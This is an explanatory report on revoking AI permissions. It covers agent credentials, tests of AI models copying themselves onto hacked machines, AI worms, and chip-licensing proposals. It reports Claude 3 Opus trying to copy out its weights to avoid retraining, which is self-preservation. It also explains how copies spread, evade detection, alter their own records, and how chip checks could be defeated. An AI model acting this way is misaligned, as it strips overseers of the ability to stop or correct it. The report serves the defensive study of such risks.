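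Zhu and Wang tested their system on 32 cases, of which 14 should have been allowed and 18 refused, and it decided all of them correctly. A rule that let any agent continue while its session was open got 14 right, and one that refused every changed version got 18. Revoking along the chain of delegation got 23 right. Checking each new version separately got 29, but missed the doubled budget. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and their system never left both versions active.

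The researchers wrote the simplified rules themselves rather than testing commercial products, and they also chose the cases. The prototype didn't verify who sent each request. In a real system, a copy that stole another version's credential might pass as that version. The two would then share one budget, so the theft wouldn't double it, but the copy could use up all of it.

### Who is responsible for the agent

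A service might give every agent an identifier and block those that misbehave. Bucci and colleagues compare this to noting the serial number of a car that has hit yours. The number may help you keep that car off the road, but the driver can get another car. Similarly, someone whose agent has lost its permission can start a new agent with the same behavior and a new name.

They conclude that an identifier is most useful when it leads to a responsible person or company. An agent that exists for a few seconds can't pay damages, and punishing it would be unlikely to deter the next one. A service that has verified the customer behind an agent can also refuse that customer's other agents. It is less clear who should be held responsible. Bucci and colleagues suggest the person who gave the agent its task, or perhaps the provider of the model or tools, but they admit that blaming the person may be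 unfair if the instructions were harmless.

They also doubt that agents can keep secrets, since a cleverly worded message might persuade one to reveal its key. Among other measures, they propose giving the agent no keys. An ordinary program would hold the keys and make approved requests on the agent's behalf, so the operator could cut the agent off at that program.

### Suppliers who haven't heard

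At 3:10, the ordering agent orders a freezer from a second supplier by email. This supplier has filled many of the agent's orders before, doesn't check tokens and doesn't know about the revocation. The restaurant chain may still have to pay for the freezer.

The law distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which the principal has given it, from its apparent authority, which other people reasonably believe it has because of how the principal has presented it. Revocation ends the actual authority, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a company that has presented an AI agent as authorized remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The paper relies on rules that courts developed for human agents. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader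 who didn't know he was insane.

A credential check can block the order and also reduce this risk. A supplier that accepts an order after the agent's credential fails a check will find it hard to argue that it reasonably trusted the agent. The chain can also agree with its regular suppliers that a revocation counts as notice once it appears in a shared register, but this doesn't bind suppliers that haven't signed the agreement.

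### An agent with no credentials

Even if every issuer revokes the purchasing agent's credentials and every gateway and supplier rejects them, the agent's program keeps running. It can read public websites, work on files it has already saved and use any service that doesn't require a credential. If it has somebody else's password, it can use that until the owner changes it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that revocation doesn't affect a copy made outside the chain of delegation, because the copy has no credential to revoke. Services can refuse to deal with such a copy, but only if they check for credentials. Revoking credentials limits what an agent can access, but stopping the program requires control of the computer it runs on or the model it uses. Stopping it becomes harder if the agent can move to another computer.

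## AI models that copy themselves: what the tests show

If an agent moves to another computer but keeps calling a hosted model, the provider can still cut off its access. To run without the provider, the agent has to move the model as well. Self-replication means that a model puts a working copy of its weights and supporting software on another machine without human help. The supporting software includes the program that runs the weights and a harness, which lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps.

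RepliBench, a set of tests published by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities. A model has to get resources such as a server, obtain its own weights, start a copy on the new machine, and keep that copy running for a long time. Obtaining the weights is trivial for an open-weight model, but a hosted model would have to steal them from its developer.

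### Early tests

In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B, to start a second copy of themselves on the same computer. Neither was among the most capable models of the time. Each model had to work out which programs it depended on and get them running again. It didn't have to find another machine, so the test left out much of what makes self-replication hard.

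A later Fudan test included a target for the copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target.

RepliBench tested the four abilities separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. Given ten tries at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the families. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the tests, found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to deploy copies and keep access to the machines. The institute didn't claim that a model able to do every task could also replicate from start to finish. Failures add up, so a model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time will get through all four only 41% of the time.

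### Palisade: from 6% to 81% in a year

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They gave each model one prompt, a computer holding a set of weights, and the address of a second computer with a deliberate security flaw. A run succeeded if the copy on the second computer answered requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
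|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
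| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models are hosted and had no access to theirs, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore measures how much better Claude became at installing another company's model. Anthropic could have stopped any of its models partway through by closing the account, but the Qwen copies already in place would have kept running.

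Claude improved mainly at transferring the weights after breaking into the second computer. Opus 4 took full control of that computer in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 runs and transferred the weights in all 35.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting them would lower its rate to 15%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, because rewording the task got past some refusals, and anyone who has an open-weight model can train its refusals away.

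Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and started it against a new target, where it succeeded in 9% of runs. The rate was 6% at the next target, again leaving out refusals. With one attempt at each step, a chain would get through all three targets about once in a thousand times, but a copy can try again after a failure. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

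The targets were easy to break into because each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, and the model knew where to find the flaw. Each target also needed at least one data-center graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large AI models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both poorly protected and powerful enough. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert said the trend was new, which seems the right conclusion to draw from such an artificial test.

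### A worm that chooses its own methods

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI worm in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. In 15 runs of seven days each, it took control of an average of 23 machines and started a copy of itself on 20, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

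Most of these copies did not include the model's weights. Only five of the machines counted as having a GPU, and on the rest the worm installed only its harness, which sent prompts to a model on another machine. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for the whole network on a shared pool of GPUs. In a smaller, separate test, they checked whether the worm could also install the model on a machine with its own GPU, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). That test is better evidence of self-replication, although the worm still used ready-made tools to install itself because the model made too many mistakes without them.

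This worm devised a way to spread to each machine, whereas each version of Conficker had a fixed set of methods. It could also read about security flaws that became public after its model's training ended, and exploit them. Because it could change its own code on a machine it had taken over, the researchers couldn't trust its records and checked every machine independently. A license check inside such a program would be no more reliable than those records.

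The 62% figure applies to a network with no antivirus software or active firewalls, where every machine had at least one flaw. Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how far the worm would spread in a real company, where defenders would try to stop it but an attacker would also try to hide it.

### Anthropic: TV boxes and other cheap devices

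The Palisade copies and the worm's model both needed a GPU, which most computers a worm could reach don't have. On October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, reported experiments with much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types of device. In another, the researchers split Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

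The third experiment tested whether models could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but failed to combine them. In a related test, small models left notes for later copies, and the success rate for setting up a copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

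GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). It did not copy its own weights onto those devices, which were too small to run it. The devices also had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their caveat: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

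Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, one would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and small models that carry their own weights might be able to replicate soon after. They called this a rough estimate. As of early December, no published test appears to have shown a small model completing the whole cycle.

### Would it work outside a laboratory?

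Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, instructed them to spread and left the machines unlocked. He is right that none of this shows a model escaping onto the internet by itself. Palisade and the worm's developers also planted flaws in their targets.

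Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is showing what happens after a break-in, and that models' hacking skills are improving separately. Poorly protected devices are also plentiful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that an ordinary botnet called Kimwolf infected over two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Hosted models have also broken into well-run systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that entered three organizations' real systems during tests, though installing a copy that lasts takes much more than breaking in.

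Copying a model also creates network traffic that others could detect. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 13 hours to send from a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine the customers. But in an AI company's data center, big transfers and busy GPUs are routine. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Some of the models they tested also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without being told to, which would look even more ordinary.

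A model renting a server legitimately has to pay, and the cloud company may check its identity. This is a real barrier for a model acting alone, but it does little against the worm, which used stolen machines, or a person willing to pay. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour.

Cheap devices would limit what the copies could do. Stanciuc reports that each new copy would probably take a day or more, and that a network as large as the Kimwolf botnet would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the prices Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent that many for $100 to $160 an hour. A single cheap device also can't hold a large model. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on a small computer at home and gave it a list of three devices it could control, and the model tried to switch on a garage light that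 was not on the list and did not exist. Saxton tested only one very small model for one evening, but it is hard to imagine that model running a botnet. A population of slow, weak copies could still be a nuisance for years, as the Conficker worm was.

In all of these tests, people told the models to replicate, so the tests don't show whether a model would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In other researchers' experiments, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, against 0.5% in a control group. Revocation can fail even if models never copy themselves unprompted, because someone who has lost permission to use an open-weight model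 could deliberately launch a self-copying version.

### How fast the copies grow back

Zhou and Freeman expect a population of copies on household devices to double within days. The following arithmetic assumes a doubling time of three days and is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the authorities remove 99% of them in one day, leaving ten. Getting back to 1,000 would take 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days. Removing 99.9% would leave a single copy and delay the recovery by only ten more days.

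Steady removal works differently. A population that doubles every three days grows by 26% a day, so 1,000 copies become 1,260. If the authorities then remove 21%, about 995 are left. For a doubling time of D days, the share they have to remove each day just to stop the growth is

break-even removal = 1 − 2^(−1/D)

| Doubling time | Daily removal needed to stop growth | Time for 10 copies to reach 1,000 |
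|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 7 days |
| 3 days | 21% | 20 days |
| 7 days | 9% | 47 days |

If copies double every three days, about 21% must be removed each day just to keep the number steady. Removing slightly more than that works slowly. At 25% a day, reducing 1,000 copies to one would take about four months, compared with 15 days at 50% a day. Infections with the Conficker worm fell by only about 0.13% a day. That figure is net of new infections, so people were cleaning machines faster than it suggests, but probably nowhere near 21% a day.

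Real populations don't double forever, because they run out of suitable machines. The worm in Guan and colleagues' network spread at a roughly constant pace at first, then slowed when only the machines that were difficult to infect remained. Fixing the flaw on each cleaned machine would help by reducing the number of suitable machines, since otherwise another copy can infect it again. However, the ten copies that survive a sweep are likely to be the hardest to find, so the second sweep may do worse than the first.

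### What a copy still needs

A copy that carries its own weights and harness will keep answering questions even if the developer revokes the license, closes the model's download page and shuts down its own servers. The copy has no account with the developer and runs without renewing its license. Unlike a website with a revoked certificate, it doesn't depend on anyone accepting it.

A copy needs electricity and a machine with enough memory. To spread, it also needs a network connection and new machines, or the money to rent them. Many copies need more. The worm's copies on small devices had to use a model on another machine, so disconnecting every machine that held the weights would have left them unable to choose their next step. A copy that downloads its weights needs a website that still offers them. To send email or make payments, a copy needs credentials, which the issuer can revoke.

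Owners, internet providers and cloud companies control most of these things, but they have to discover a copy before they can act on it. The machine's chips are the only thing every copy uses at every moment, and today they run any weights loaded into them without checking for a license.

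## Chips that stop without a renewed license

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but a chip that can run a large model is expensive, and only a few companies can make one. Several research groups have therefore proposed that an issuer license each chip for a limited amount of work. A chip without a current license would stop, however many copies of the weights its owner had.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes such a system in detail. RAND, a research organization, proposed a similar one the same year in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

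### How offline licensing works

Researchers call the idea offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a connection to the issuer while it works. Designs differ, but a typical one has these steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. It also stores the issuer's public key, which lets the chip check the issuer's signature.
2. The chip keeps a counter of the work it may still do, in memory that its owner can't rewrite.
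3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip produces a request containing its identity and a new random number, and signs the request with its secret key.
4. The issuer checks the request. If the owner may continue, it signs a license that names the chip, the random number and an amount of work, such as 720 hours at full speed.
5. The owner loads the license onto the chip, over a network or from a USB drive.
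6. The chip checks the signature, the name and the random number, then adds the new allowance to its counter.
7. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows to a fraction of its normal speed.

If someone copies the license to another chip, it fails at step 6 because the license names the original chip. Changing the name makes the issuer's signature invalid. Loading the license twice onto the right chip doesn't work either, since the chip accepts each random number only once. People can still copy the weights, but each copy needs a licensed chip to run.

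As with other leases, the issuer revokes a license by not renewing it. The chip counts work because its owner could set back an ordinary clock, but this also lets the owner ration what is left:

days until the chip stops = hours of work left / hours used per day

A chip just licensed for 720 hours of use can run continuously for 30 days, or eight hours a day for 90 days. Someone with 1,000 such chips could run 100 at a time for 300 days. A 24-hour allowance would cut the work the chips could do without renewal to a thirtieth, but a day-long outage at the issuer would then stop every chip in continuous use.

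Attackers extracted secret keys from film players, and a chip's owner could try the same. One compromised player was enough to unlock a film for everyone, but disabling the counter in one chip would unlock only that chip, so an attack that takes a laboratory several hours per chip would be a poor way to unlock a data center. A flaw that software can exploit would be much worse, because the same program could unlock every chip of that type.

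### Licensing a model instead of a chip

An offline license doesn't depend on what the chip is computing. If the issuer refuses to renew it, everything on that chip stops, including the revoked model. The issuer can withdraw permission from a single model only if it knows which model the chip is running.

A chip could use remote attestation to prove which software and weights a machine has loaded. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The firmware records a hash of the next program before starting it, each later program does the same, and the last one records a hash of the weights. The issuer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the list of hashes. The owner can't reuse an old answer because it would contain a different number.

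According to CNAS, Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The same technique can prove a claim about a computation without revealing the owner's data.

An issuer could refuse to license any chip that reported a revoked model. But changing one number in a model's weights changes the hash, so a list of banned models would be easy to evade. A list of approved models would be much stricter, because chips would run only those models. Everyone who adapted a model would then have to register the new version before using it, and Hugging Face alone hosts a huge number of adapted models. That burden might be acceptable for a few very large data centers, but probably not for every university laboratory.

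Attestation also fails if someone extracts the key that signs the list, as the TEE.fail researchers did with Intel and AMD processors.

### What current chips can already do

CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. On an iPhone, for example, these features prevent users from installing unauthorized apps. Some commercial hardware also has operating licenses. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

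A basic version might not need new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes offline licensing that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update, potentially within a year. The chip would need to verify that its firmware is genuine, block older versions from being reinstalled, and have secure memory for the counter. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do all of this. The design would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, though these might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

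The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets a higher standard, requiring that any bypass of the check, even by sophisticated tampering, leave the chip permanently unusable. It also calls for a mechanism whose rules decision-makers can change without changing the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding such mechanisms to AI chips as a basis for international agreements.

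A more recent design would put thousands of small security blocks inside each chip. Each block would check for a current license and could halt essential operations, so defeating one block would achieve little.

| Feature | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Firmware checks and remote attestation | Already in some chips on sale |
| A license check and work counter | A firmware update on suitable chips, perhaps within a year |
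| Strong protection against tampering | 18 months to four years of development, by CNAS's estimate |
| Thousands of security blocks in each chip | A new generation of chips |

CNAS suggests introducing these protections in stages. Chips designed to show visible signs of tampering could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. If a government refuses inspections, the chips would have to resist tampering altogether, and those are the hardest to build.

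### The Chip Security Act and location checks

Congress is much closer to requiring location checks than operating licenses. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced American chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

One way to locate a chip is to time its answers, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* explains. A secure server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

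greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply after three milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The area within that distance also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the system needs several servers or a shorter delay to identify the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

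The bill may not lead to location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad within a year of the law taking effect. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or even periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman has no legal training but sensibly objects that unless inspections are random or at short notice, the owner can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

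On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. The defense bill had not become law as of December 4, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

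Even if the act passes, it won't make any chip stop working, so a smuggler could disconnect a chip from the internet and keep using it. Location checks would be much more effective if chips also needed a license, since the issuer could refuse to renew it for any chip that responded from the wrong country or didn't respond.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the act, proposed time-limited licenses for chips and international cooperation on licensing them in his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

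On November 30, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use a location-checking tool called Fleet Intelligence. It gave no starting date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors over 100,000 GPUs. It shows where they are, tracks their condition and checks their integrity, but Nvidia doesn't describe any function that would shut one down.

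### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has opposed remote shutdown. In August 2025 it was defending itself after China's regulator had summoned it over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company replied in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and noted that hospitals use them in CT scanners and airports in radar systems. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

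The operating licenses CNAS had proposed were narrower than the switch Nvidia described. They would mainly apply to specialized data center chips, not to those in CT scanners, and would not involve secret monitoring. The customer would know about the license before buying the chip. An offline license also needs no channel through which a hacker could send a shutdown command.

Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer. An attacker who kept the issuer from signing licenses would eventually stop every chip that depended on it, including those running hospital software in a data center. Longer allowances would help, but they would also slow revocation. If an attacker stole the issuer's private key, they could sign licenses for any chip, and the issuer could no longer stop a chip by refusing to renew its license. The manufacturer would have to replace the matching public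 key in every chip, including those never online.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Nvidia's own tool now makes the objection look weaker, at least for software that reports a location. The tool doesn't show whether a license check could survive physical attacks.

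### Who signs the licenses

If an American company or agency signed the licenses, the US government could order it to stop signing them. A letter to the issuer like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could eventually stop all work on the affected chips, including every model, whoever developed it.

Foreign governments might respond by buying other chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this argument against the Chip Security Act, which requires only tracking. An operating license would give those governments a stronger reason to switch suppliers, because a foreign issuer could turn off their computers. Some buyers would probably stay as long as nobody else sold chips as good, but a country that expected to depend on licensed chips for decades would have a reason to pay for an alternative.

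Several countries could share the decision. If there are n signers and a license needs k signatures, the number that must refuse in order to stop a chip is

n − k + 1

With five signers, a rule that requires all five signatures lets any one country stop the chip by refusing to sign. If the rule requires three signatures, the chip stops only when three signers refuse, and if it requires one, only when all five refuse. Requiring fewer signatures better protects customers from pressure by one government, but it also makes it easier for a customer's friends to block a justified revocation.

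### Chips without a license check

Chips already in data centers would keep running without a license unless their owners installed new firmware. A cloud company might install it to keep its supplier happy, but someone who wanted to keep a revoked model would not. Protection against returning to old firmware doesn't help if the owner never installs the new version.

There are many of these chips. Lawfare reports that a January 2026 rule let companies export to China up to half as many of two advanced chips as they sold in the United States. That limit was equivalent to nearly 900,000 Nvidia H200s, so US sales of those two types alone were equivalent to about 1.8 million. If 1% of these stayed in use without a license, that would be 18,000. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 12 can hold the weights of Kimi K3, and 18,000 could hold 1,500 copies.

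Replacing the old chips would probably take most of a decade. The estimate below assumes that manufacturers started work in December 2026 and sold only licensed chips as soon as CNAS's development period ended, and that owners used old chips for six years. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years.

| Development time | Only licensed chips on sale from | Last unlicensed chips retire |
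|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2034 |
| Four years | End of 2030 | End of 2036 |

The real date could easily be later, because chips often work long after their owners have written them off. Someone determined to run a revoked model could buy these chips second-hand. A firmware update would bring cooperative owners' chips under the system much sooner.

Unlicensed chips' share of the world's AI computing power would fall faster than their number. If total computing power doubled every year and all new chips were licensed, the old ones would provide at most an eighth of it after three years. This would help a regulator control the training of the largest new models, which takes huge numbers of chips. Running a copy of an existing model takes far fewer, so for stopping copies, the number of old chips still working matters more than their share.

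China also makes its own AI chips, and the American rules would not put a license check in them. Lawfare's comparison implies that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. CNAS argues that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips is in those countries. But a revoked model can also run on less advanced chips, although it would run more slowly or need more of them.

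Smaller models don't need data center chips. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, has 27 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Anthropic's researchers ran a smaller model across cheap TV boxes. CNAS would leave most consumer devices out of its system. Including them would put a license check in ordinary people's computers and phones, where Nvidia's objections are much stronger.

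## What technical conditions revocation needs

Licensed AI chips are still a proposal, but browser makers, film studios, software vendors and AI companies have all tried revocation. The table's last column gives the share that stopped, where someone has measured it.

| Case | Who checks the permission | If the check fails or gets no answer | How long a permission lasts unrenewed | Can the issuer tell copies apart? | Share stopped |
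|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | The visitor's browser | Browsers mostly accepted the certificate | Up to 200 days for new ones | No, a stolen key is identical | Unknown; Chrome's list held 0.35% of revocations in 2015 |
| Film discs (AACS) | The player, with keys that must fit the disc | The disc stays locked | Indefinitely for old discs | Players yes, decrypted films no | All revoked players on new discs, none on old ones |
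| Subscription software (Adobe) | The program itself | It runs until the grace period ends | About 129 days | By customer account | No figure |
| Botnets (Conficker) | Nobody | No check | Indefinitely | Roughly, by internet address | About 37% a year |
| Hosted model (Fable 5) | The provider and its cloud partners | The request fails | Until the provider ends it | Customers had no copies | All authorized access, within hours |
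| Downloadable model (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Nobody | No check | Indefinitely | Only exact copies | Unknown; many stayed in use |
| Agent credentials (test with eight gateways) | Gateways | Gateways that missed the notice let the agent through | Often up to an hour | Only if each agent has its own credential | 113 of 225 forbidden requests |
| Self-copying models (tests) | Nobody | No check | Indefinitely | No | Nobody has tried |
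| Licensed chips (proposal) | The chip | It stops or slows when its allowance runs out | 30 days of continuous use, in the earlier example | Chips yes, models only with attestation | Not in use |

The last column mixes machines, requests and list entries, so it can't be used to rank the cases. Still, revocation was complete only for new discs and for Fable 5. In both cases, the user needed something that the issuer still had to supply. Seven conditions explain most of the other differences.

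### Telling copies apart

To revoke one permission without affecting others, an issuer must be able to identify the instance that has it. AACS could exclude a single player because each player had its own set of keys. For AI agents, Surapani and colleagues recommend a register that gives each agent a unique identifier and records its owner, its operator and the tools it may use. The register lists each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so ending an agent's permission doesn't erase the record of what it did.

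The Fable 5 shutdown counts against the condition that an issuer must be able to identify holders, because it worked by cutting off everyone. An issuer willing to stop every holder doesn't need to identify any of them. But if copies are spread over other people's machines, the issuer needs at least a count of them to know whether it has stopped them all, and the Conficker worm showed that such a count can be very rough.

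### Depending on something that others control

For revocation to work, the software must need something that another party can withhold, such as a server, a credential or a licensed chip. A decrypted film doesn't depend on anything like this, and neither do a model's weights on a private computer.

Coreflood is a partial exception, since it didn't need its operators' servers to run but still shut down when sent a stop command. An issuer could build a similar command into a licensed program, but a holder who wanted to keep the program could remove the command, which the owners of computers infected with Coreflood had no reason to do.

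### Refusing by default

For revocation to work, whoever controls a resource the software needs must check that the license is still valid, and must refuse access if the check gets no answer. Browsers mostly accepted a website's certificate even when they got no answer about whether it had been revoked. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes that a separate program, the broker, make every change for agents that manage cloud systems. The broker blocks all requests if it can't reach the service that records revocations.

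With strict checks, a fault in the checking service can stop honest users. Mac users had a similar problem on November 12, 2020, the day Apple released the Big Sur version of macOS. When a user opens an app, a Mac may check with an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. That afternoon the server became very slow, and apps on many Macs hung or took minutes to open. The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020) reported that the trouble lasted about an hour, while The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reported that it lasted several hours.

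Apple had designed the check to fail open. *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020) explains that a Mac skips the check if it can't reach the server. In this case the server was reachable but slow, so the Macs kept waiting. Users found that they could open their apps by disconnecting from the internet, according to reports collected in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020).

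The outage would have been much worse if the check had really failed closed, meaning that it blocked apps whenever it couldn't get an answer. Disconnecting from the internet would not have helped, and a Mac on a plane might not have opened its apps even when the central service was working. The outage is good evidence that even a brief fault in a central check can disrupt many people, but refusing by default would cause more disruption than this outage did.

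In iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*, Apple said that a configuration error had kept Macs from storing the server's earlier answers, and that a second error in its delivery network had added to the delay. Apple fixed the problem by letting Macs store answers for longer. Jeff Johnson, the Mac developer who had traced the fault to this server, noticed that the period had apparently increased from five minutes to half a day. A Mac with a fresh answer can now open apps normally during an outage of several hours, but it may also keep opening an app for up to half a day after Apple revokes the developer's certificate.

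Apple also promised a setting to let users opt out of the checks. Its current support page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, doesn't mention one. Such a setting would suit people who value their independence from Apple's servers, but it would let the holder decide whether the checks happen.

### Expiring unless renewed

A permission should lapse unless the issuer renews it. If it lapses after an hour, misuse can continue for only about an hour after a revocation, but any longer outage of the issuer also stops every honest holder. If Apple's trouble did last several hours, requiring hourly renewal would have stopped every Mac app.

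Shorter outages do less damage if holders renew early. Suppose a lease lasts for a time L, holders renew it after a time R, and their renewals are spread evenly. When an outage starts, each holder has between L − R and L left. An outage of length D therefore stops

share stopped = (D − (L − R)) / R

of the holders, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. If holders renew a one-hour lease only at the last minute, a 15-minute outage stops a quarter of them. If they renew every 30 minutes, the same outage stops nobody, and a 45-minute outage stops half.

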